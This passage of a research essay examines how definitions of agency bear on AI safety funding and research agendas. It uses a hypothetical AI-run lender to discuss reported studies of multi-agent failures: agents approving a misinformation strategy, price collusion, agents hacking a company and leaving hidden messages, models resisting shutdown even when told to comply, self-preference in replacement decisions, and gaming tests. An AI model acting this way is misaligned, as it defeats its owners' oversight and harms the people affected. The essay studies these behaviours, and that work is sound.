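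New incidents can also change priorities, but AISI's report on Mythos 5 can't explain the joint multi-agent call, because the call opened in June 2026 and the report came out in August. Earlier evidence did influence Open Philanthropy. One reason it gave for its 2025 call was that developers had failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications.

Commercial interest is harder to assess. Transformer reports that the Alignment Project began with computing resources from Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and with venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". The UK government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. A company that wants to sell a reliable assistant has a reason to pay for research on single models, however it defines an agent. But commercial interest can also lead funders away from that research,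 since the multi-agent funders exclude problems that companies are likely to solve themselves.

Even if these explanations are correct, the definition could have influenced funding at an earlier stage. A funder that fears hidden goals may hire people who study them, and their expertise will then seem to explain its grants.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has a funding history long enough to test some of these explanations. Researchers ask how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. For example, what probability should it give to the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7, before calculating the digit? Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Researchers also ask how a program can reason reliably about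 programs like itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, made this its main research area in 2013. If the definition of agency drove the money, Open Philanthropy should have supported MIRI enthusiastically. It shared MIRI's worry about advanced AI with the wrong goals, and few researchers studied goal-directed agents more directly than MIRI's.

Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. In 2016 it reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. The reviewers thought most of the work was difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the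 reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

There was also a strong consensus among the advisers that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 for one year.

The funder's reasons for giving any money had little to do with MIRI's theorems. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted to bring more people into the field, and valued having some researchers who expected standard approaches to fail. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and mentioned that the two organisations had similar values, particularly on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It also thought MIRI deserved some compensation for the time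 its staff had spent on the review. It did not dispute MIRI's idea of an agent.

| Award date | Sum | Period | What settled the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A compromise between nothing and $1.5 million a year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgements of a committee |
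| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgements of a committee |

The 2017 increase is the closest this history comes to a funder changing course after an argument. MIRI had developed "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time, and a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now had a better case for thinking the research might be extremely valuable. The review changed Open Philanthropy's view of the work's quality, and perhaps of its chances of success, but not its view of what agents are.

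Later decisions are harder to interpret because the size of the grant changed a great deal with almost no change in the published reasons. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The 2019 sum in the table includes money it added that November. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large.

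Records of the 2020 grant differ on its size. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure. MIRI (2020) announced that another donor, Ben Delo, would provide the difference. That partnership fell through, and an update to Karnofsky's *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) confirms that Open Philanthropy's main funders paid the whole amount, so the higher figure is correct.

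The four grants total about $14.6 million, but we can't count all of it as money for agent foundations. Open Philanthropy gave it as general support, and all but $500,000 came after MIRI had begun to shift its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. MIRI recalls that by December 2020 its leaders thought this newer programme had "largely failed" too.

### MIRI's change of course and later funding

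In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that alignment researchers would finish in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team. Its senior figures Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI still praised the team's work and considered keeping the team as a separately funded group, but decided against it.

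Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had found no new grant after more than a month. He asked readers to support him through Patreon.

Some money for agent foundations came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants. By a rough count, at least five recipients in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) work on agent foundations: the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth and James Payor. Together they were due about $1.4 million, or 4 per cent of the round. MIRI was to receive half of the Eisenstat grant on the programme's behalf, so it still had some ties to the field. For 2026, the fund lists another $203,000 for the Field Network's technical research.

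The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) has also funded related mathematics, but for a different reason. It gave $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on decision theory and game theory. The foundation wanted to prevent AI systems from failing to cooperate, whereas MIRI wanted to understand ideal reasoning so that people could build a powerful AI system safely.

The largest grant came in July 2026, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to Resolution, a non-profit that had launched the month before under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The full grant would be about 11 times the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

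Nobody outside Resolution can say how much of this money will go to agent foundations. Resolution lists it among many areas of interest, alongside Scientist AI and theories of how neural networks learn, and plans to start with only some of them. It argues that theory has become more practical because AI systems can now do much of the work. Its main example is an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in a plane.

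### Did the definition change, or the chance of success?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy doubted that agent foundations would produce useful results soon enough. MIRI came to share this doubt in 2024. In 2026, Resolution promised to make theoretical research faster by automating it. The published reasons at each stage are mostly about progress and time, and none refers to a new view of what an agent is.

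However, the advisers' remark about deep learning may have meant that the theory would take more than 20 years, or that neural networks would not resemble MIRI's ideal agents closely enough for the theory to apply. The second would be a disagreement about agency, or at least about which systems have it. Open Philanthropy published only its conclusions on this point, so we can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

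The reasons given for the 2026 grant are uncertain too, because they come from the recipient, Resolution. Resolution also had well-known leaders and asked when much more money was available. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant in only six weeks. It may not have changed its mind much about theory, since its 2025 call had already invited theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly, which some of Resolution's founders study.

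A conceptual argument can change what an organisation does. MIRI's founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. The change came from a new belief about how intelligence relates to goals, rather than from anything about the technology, but Yudkowsky could have held either belief with the same definition of an agent.

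### When evaluators judge the same applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round provides a different kind of test. Twelve evaluators worked on behalf of the donor Jaan Tallinn, with six in the "Main" group and three each in the "Freedom" and "Fairness" groups. All of them could assess the same applications, so a difference between the groups can't come from what the applicants wrote. The fund also simulated an extra evaluator by averaging everyone's judgements.

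| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agent foundations recipients | $554,000 | $581,000 | $0 | $302,000 | $1,437,000 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 | $706,000 |

The Main and Freedom groups each gave about 4 per cent of their money to agent foundations. They differed greatly in how much they gave PIBBSS, whose name suggests an interest in agency beyond machines. An applicant's funding could therefore depend heavily on who assessed the application, even when the applicant's idea of agency stayed the same.

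The disagreement was smaller than these figures suggest, though. Evaluators stated the value of each *additional* dollar, so a large sum from one group gave the others less reason to contribute. Also, most of the PIBBSS money was promised as a match for donations from elsewhere.

One of the Fairness evaluators was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who developed a four-part definition of agency with Iason Gabriel. Her group gave nothing to the five agent foundations recipients. The group's concern with fairness is a simpler explanation for this than her definition, and two other people shared the decision.

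Tallinn chose to delegate to people with different priorities, and the round supported work ranging from AI forecasting to screening synthetic DNA. Other funders spread their money for similar reasons. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI partly for its unusual approach, and Resolution describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail. A funder unsure where the danger lies can support work based on several definitions of agency without accepting any of them, so it is hard to tell from its grants which one it believes.

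### Why enactive research is missing

The simplest explanation for the lack of enactive projects in the alignment calls is that enactive philosophers deny the risk from misaligned machines. This is partly true of Heylighen, but not of Cannon or of Barandiaran and Almendros, who take the risk more seriously.

Enactive research may fail to get alignment money simply because it is far from machine learning. Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that MIRI had too little experience of machine learning, although MIRI was more alarmed about AI than almost anyone. An applicant who proposed to study bacteria would probably have faced the same complaint, even if she was equally alarmed. Rafiee and Sutton's work would help to test this explanation, because it brings enactive ideas into reinforcement learning. If projects like theirs also failed to get alignment money, distance from machine learning could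 not be the whole reason.

Hardly anyone may also have applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its successful applicants, so its list can't show whether enactive researchers applied and were turned down. Funders could largely settle the question by publishing the number of applications in each subject, without naming anyone. Until they do, the absence of enactive grants is not evidence that funders have rejected the enactive definition.

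### How the field forms its priorities

Some people may not apply for grants because they never come across the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how AI safety researchers come to share values and ways of producing knowledge, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their opening example, a student joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models. If she later applied for a grant, she would already know which dangers the field takes seriously.

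This suggests that definitions and grants might match because they share a cause. If researchers and funders read the same books and meet in the same places, they may adopt the same idea of what an agent is without either persuading the other. Open Philanthropy's remark about MIRI's values is a direct example of this closeness. Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project for AISI have since helped found Resolution, so people from one small circle have worked for both a funder and a recipient.

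Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened this community in 2022. The fund collapsed with his company, but the community kept its influence, so its ideas evidently didn't depend on that one source of money. The study makes the common cause plausible by describing how people spread ideas, but it doesn't measure how much any idea changed a grant, so it doesn't show how large the common cause's effect is.

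Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how universities were at the centre of early AI research, but the people most worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world. That could make it harder for an academic philosopher of biology to learn what funders want, or to find colleagues who know the funders. Agent foundations researchers have those close contacts, but there are few of them. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference planned for about 35 participants. The conference may be small by choice, but a field of roughly that size couldn't absorb $160 million quickly, however much a funder liked its definition of agency.

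The definition of "AI safety" may affect grants more than the definition of agency does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that counting all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research conflicts with the way many researchers and organisations talk, since they often describe the field's purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems. A project on sycophantic chatbots could fall outside that narrower purpose even if the applicant and funder agreed on what an agent is.

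### The evidence for each link

There is moderate evidence that definitions determine where some authors see danger, but weak evidence that they do so for funders. MacDermott and colleagues argue explicitly from goal-directedness to the danger of capable adversaries, and Heylighen argues from self-production to safety. But Cannon starts from much the same idea as Heylighen and reaches a different conclusion. Most of the multi-agent call would still apply under a different definition.

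The evidence is stronger that people's view of the danger affects which research they choose. MIRI changed its purpose when it stopped expecting intelligent machines to be moral, and the multi-agent funders published their fears before inviting research on them. Yet MIRI also dropped agent foundations while it was as worried as ever, because it thought time was running out. People with the same fear can therefore change their research when they change their estimate of what they can finish.

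Funders pay for research that fits their view of the danger, and Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to explain the fit. This fit helps determine which projects are eligible, but it explains much less about the size of the grants. The size of MIRI's grants depended on outside reviews, committees and doubts about progress.

The evidence linking a definition of agency all the way to a grant is weak. None of these grants was clearly decided by a disagreement about what an agent is. A funder could test the link cheaply by sending its evaluators copies of one proposal, differing only in how the opening paragraph defines agency. If the scores differed consistently between versions, the definition would be affecting funding.

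## Where the research agendas conflict and where they fit together

Two researchers who define agency differently may disagree only about what the word means, or they may also make different predictions. Even if they agree about everything else, they may compete for the same grant.

If a disagreement disappears when both sides describe the system without the word "agent", it was only about the word. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts choosing the means to a goal as a kind of agency, whoever set the goal. Enactive philosophers also require an agent to have goals of its own. Both sides can accept that a language model chooses some of its means and gets its goals from a user, so here they disagree only about whether to call the model an agent.

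If one researcher expects a model to resist shutdown and another doesn't, changing the vocabulary won't help, but an experiment might.

Agendas that support each other can still compete for money and people, because money and time spent on one aren't available for the other. Some of these agendas have very few researchers. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on extending alignment to things like cultures and markets. If two of them left to study the internals of language models, that agenda would lose at least a fifth of its workforce.

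### A lending firm run by AI systems

*A Phylogeny of Agents*, an essay from the research group Equilibria Network, is part of that agenda. It describes a hypothetical firm made up entirely of AI systems. Suppose this firm lends money. A manager agent divides up the work, a marketing agent finds borrowers, a pricing agent sets interest rates, and a reviewer agent must approve any change in lending policy. The firm's human owners can in principle shut it down.

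Each account of agency would lead a researcher to look at something different:

| Account | What she would examine | What would count as failure | What she might miss | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | The beliefs and intentions behind each decision | An agent knowingly breaks the lending rules | Harm that no agent intends | Inspect and correct the inner states |
| Intentional stance and MEG | Which goal best predicts each agent's choices | The best-fitting goal is not the owners' goal | A goal that appears only in untested situations | Test in more varied settings and retrain |
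| Enactive account | The people with something at stake | Borrowers trust a system that cannot care about them, or people lose control of it | Resistance from a system with nothing at stake | Keep important decisions with people |
| Distributed agency | Messages, roles and incentives | The agents cause harm together | One agent that can break the rules | Change the rules or the links between agents |
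| Separable properties | How much autonomy, planning and access each agent has | An agent has more of these than its job requires | Agency that arises when the parts are connected | Remove a property, such as the power to pay out money |

### Every part passes its test and the firm does harm

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built something close to this firm in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In their AI consultancy, copies of one language model played managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. The ten assignments came from real cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. One was to raise a regional bank's profits and market presence. Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement.

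The researchers gave the same assignments to a single copy of the model, Claude Opus 4.1. The groups' proposals were better for business but worse ethically. In a sample of 74 proposals, human raters gave the groups an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single copies 0.72. Single copies refused assignments more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in an AI grader's scores.

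The transcripts suggest that things went wrong partly because agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider ethics. A single copy, which saw the whole problem, always did. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this study and argues that aligned systems can form harmful groups. The study doesn't quite show that, because a model that scores 0.72 on its own is already flawed. But the argument doesn't require a perfect model. Suppose one of the lender's agents can look up borrowers' religion but can't influence interest rates, while another sets the rates but has no access to personal data. Neither could charge people more because of their religion on its own, but the two could do so together.

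*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen with only three capabilities, if the harmful one requires both of the others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for two agents that are each safe in isolation. These proofs show that testing the parts can't guarantee a safe firm, but they don't show how often real firms would fail.

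Agents can also go wrong together because of what they expect from each other. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it and stop it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, describe two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or shut itself off. The same payoffs could describe two of the lender's agents, each responsible for its own department's deposits at a bank that may be about to fail. The table shows what one agent gets:

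| | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test an agent alone, we assume the other has shut off. Waiting is then worth 5 and acting 4, so each agent passes. When both are running, they do best if both wait. But an agent that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both may withdraw their money without approval.

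With these numbers, acting is the better choice if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to act. The owners could therefore prevent the failure by requiring a human signature on large withdrawals, which would also assure each agent that the other had to wait.

### One part defeats sound rules

Shen and colleagues also built an AI software team to recommend news articles, and required a second coding agent to approve each piece of work. False stories tended to attract more views. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. If the lender's reviewer behaved like this, an auditor who read only the firm's rules would think its policies were properly checked.

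Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an agent that compared them could eventually identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. The models had the same kind of information, so a lender that checked every borrower with four credit agencies could still make bad lending decisions if it used the wrong model to read the reports.

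One remedy is to limit what each member can do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AI-run corporations that could employ even quite misaligned agents by giving them narrow permissions and letting them use a small share of the corporation's resources for their own purposes. Only agents that clearly shared the corporation's goals would get broad permissions.

Even this firm needs a way to tell which agents share its goals. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues more broadly that AI systems could gain nearly all the benefits of working together while two problems remained unsolved: how to shape what a new mind wants, and how to oversee a mind more capable than your own.

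### Behavioural tests and inspection of internals

Researchers who measure behaviour and researchers who look inside models compete for funding, but their findings support each other. Arghal and colleagues combine the two methods partly because a model with a bad goal may behave well during a test if that helps it achieve the goal. Inspection can also mislead, since a probe may find information that the model never uses.

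A system's choices depend on its goal and its model of the world, so someone who knows two of these three things can try to work out the third. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a system that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer who knows the goals can recover this model from the system's choices. This does not contradict Bellot and colleagues' proof that behaviour can leave a world model uncertain, because that proof concerns a system with one goal that moves to a new setting.

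At the lender, researchers could tell the pricing agent to maximise profit, then to minimise defaults, then to lend to as many people as possible. Its choices might reveal that it predicts people from one district will default. A probe could show whether the same prediction appears inside the model. The probe would be useful because the theorem assumes the system can observe its environment completely, and no lender can observe everything about a borrower's finances.

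### Individuals and groups

Accounts of individual and distributed agency differ mostly over where to draw the boundary of an agent. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and left one another hidden messages. He offers two overlapping explanations for their behaviour. Contact with the others may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. The details he reports about the incident don't favour either explanation.

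The boundary matters more when it leads to different remedies, which researchers can test separately. Shen and colleagues kept the organisation the same and replaced its members with a newer model. The table shows how far the groups' ethics scores fell below those of single agents:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
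| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Better members nearly closed the gap between single agents and groups in two tasks. In the news task, the newer model improved both equally, so the gap remained.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which kept the same agents and changed the connections between them. The agents responded differently to harmful requests when they exchanged learned internal signals instead of text. Retraining only the connections made the agents less likely to comply with such requests.

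Both remedies can therefore work. This counts against the view that improving individual agents targets "the wrong object". *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) bases that view on evidence that changing the order in which agents take part can greatly change the outcome. But Shen and colleagues tried 90 ways of organising their consultancy and found that the gap depended little on its structure, while changing the model often made a large difference.

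The remaining conflict is over whether improving the individual models in a group will eventually be enough. Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If the gap between models' scores alone and in groups closed across many tasks, that would favour working on individual models. If it persisted in tasks like the news one, that would favour working on groups. Researchers would also need to check the scores themselves, because a small gap can mean that both are bad, as with GPT-4.1, which got low ethics scores both alone and in groups.

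Even the whole firm may be too narrow a boundary. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could not message one another, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. If rival lenders' pricing agents did this with interest rates, borrowers could pay more even though each firm had passed its own audit.

### Machine drives and instrumental goals

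Some enactive philosophers and some AI safety researchers make opposite predictions about shutdown. Heylighen thinks a language model has no motive to resist people because it has no drive to survive. The argument from instrumental goals implies that an unfinished task can give it a motive, so the manager agent might resist if the lender's owners ordered it to stop halfway through a month's lending.

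*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a similar experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, o3 still avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was instructed to prioritise shutdown over everything else.

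This resistance is weaker evidence against Heylighen than it first seems. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model that valued its own survival resist *more*. The results fit better with the explanation that the models were trying to finish an assigned task and misunderstood what their users wanted.

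*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes the differences between companies' models to training choices rather than to anything inherent in language models. Thorstad adds that we have to consider all of an agent's goals together. Staying on might help the manager agent issue loans, but the agent might also want to respect its owners' wishes. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks.

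Researchers could separate the predictions by giving the same clear order to stop in two situations:

| Situation | If it has a survival drive | If it has only an instrumental goal | If it has no motive to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will finish the task | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Another agent will finish it equally well | Resists | Complies | Complies |

The table applies only if no other goal outweighs the motive to resist. If the model complied in both situations, researchers would need to vary its other goals before concluding that it had no such motive.

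*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes another useful test, in which a model decides whether to replace one AI system with a newer one. The model is the current system in some versions and the candidate in others. If the lender's manager agent invented switching costs as the current system but dismissed the same costs as the candidate, it would be biased towards keeping itself in place. If it did this even when the replacement would clearly do the job better, its task wouldn't explain the bias. An enactive philosopher could still deny that this was a true drive, perhaps by tracing it to human writing, but the prediction that models won't resist would have failed.

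### Removing agency and making agents safe

For each job, a designer usually has to choose between removing agency and making an agent safe. The lender could keep its manager agent and train it to be honest and easy to stop. Or it could follow Bengio's approach and use a system that only estimates how likely each borrower is to repay, while a person makes the decisions. It could also use both systems, at a higher cost.

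Either design may reduce performance. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents worse at their jobs. An estimator is slower to use because a person must act on its answers.

A fair test would give both designs the same budget, applicants and attackers, and compare profits, unfair refusals and unauthorised actions. Researchers would also have to check whether lenders turned the estimator back into part of an agent by adding a program that approved loans automatically. If lenders earned nearly as much without such programs and broke fewer rules, that would favour removing agency. If most of them added the programs anyway, research on making agents safe would be more useful.

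Part of this conflict is about values, which no safety test can settle. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues that even *aligned* superintelligent agents would probably cause a kind of existential catastrophe, because a good future depends on the autonomy of people and groups. A manager agent could treat every applicant for credit fairly and still leave people with no say in who gets it.

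### Does each frame have its proper use?

*A Phylogeny of Agents* offers a way to keep all of these accounts. Economists, biologists and cognitive scientists developed different ways of modelling agents because they had different things to predict. A family tree of these models might show which ones share assumptions, and so which ones researchers can safely combine.

The essay describes its automated firm as aligned from some viewpoints and misaligned from others. An economist would see it as aligned because it follows market rules and makes money for shareholders. So would a decision theorist, because its agents pursue the goals their designers chose. But a researcher who studies cooperation might find it in a dangerous race with its rivals, and a biologist might consider it too uniform to survive a shock.

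These verdicts are compatible because each answers a different question. The lender could be profitable, obedient, dangerous to others and fragile all at once. The biologist's question is a good one for AI. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code, so a lender's agents might also make the same bad loan at the same time.

A commenter on the essay objects that the frames exist only in the observer's mind. Nobody pays anyone in an ant colony, so an economist who sees "price signals" there is like someone who sees clusters in a regular grid of dots. The ants do the same thing whatever the economist thinks. The author replies that seeing clusters in the dots predicts nothing, whereas economists' mathematics helps predict how ants coordinate.

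This suggests choosing the frame that predicts best. Abel and colleagues mention a similar rule, based on Dennett's intentional stance, but think it is unclear which rules are defensible. Shah's objection to the intentional stance also applies here, since frames that have predicted equally well so far may make different predictions about a disaster. The history of each frame helps only a little, since no field developed its methods by studying firms run by AI.

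Suppose the owners want to know whether the lender will stop on command. One evaluator says it will, because every agent passed a shutdown test on its own. Another says it may not, because two departments could race to withdraw their deposits. These frames give different answers to the same question, so telling the owners that each has its proper use doesn't help them. They should test the departments together. If they can't make that test realistic, they could still act on the warning by requiring a human signature for large withdrawals, which costs little.

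The owners can't act on every warning, however, because almost any system looks dangerous in some frame. Großmann identifies a related problem with judging a system by its results. If every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, people can use the word to explain any failure after the event, and nobody can test the explanation. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called the invention aligned, but critics could call it misaligned if Transformers later did great harm. The lender's owners could avoid this problem by asking each evaluator to write down, before the firm opens, what harm to expect and what result would prove the warning wrong.
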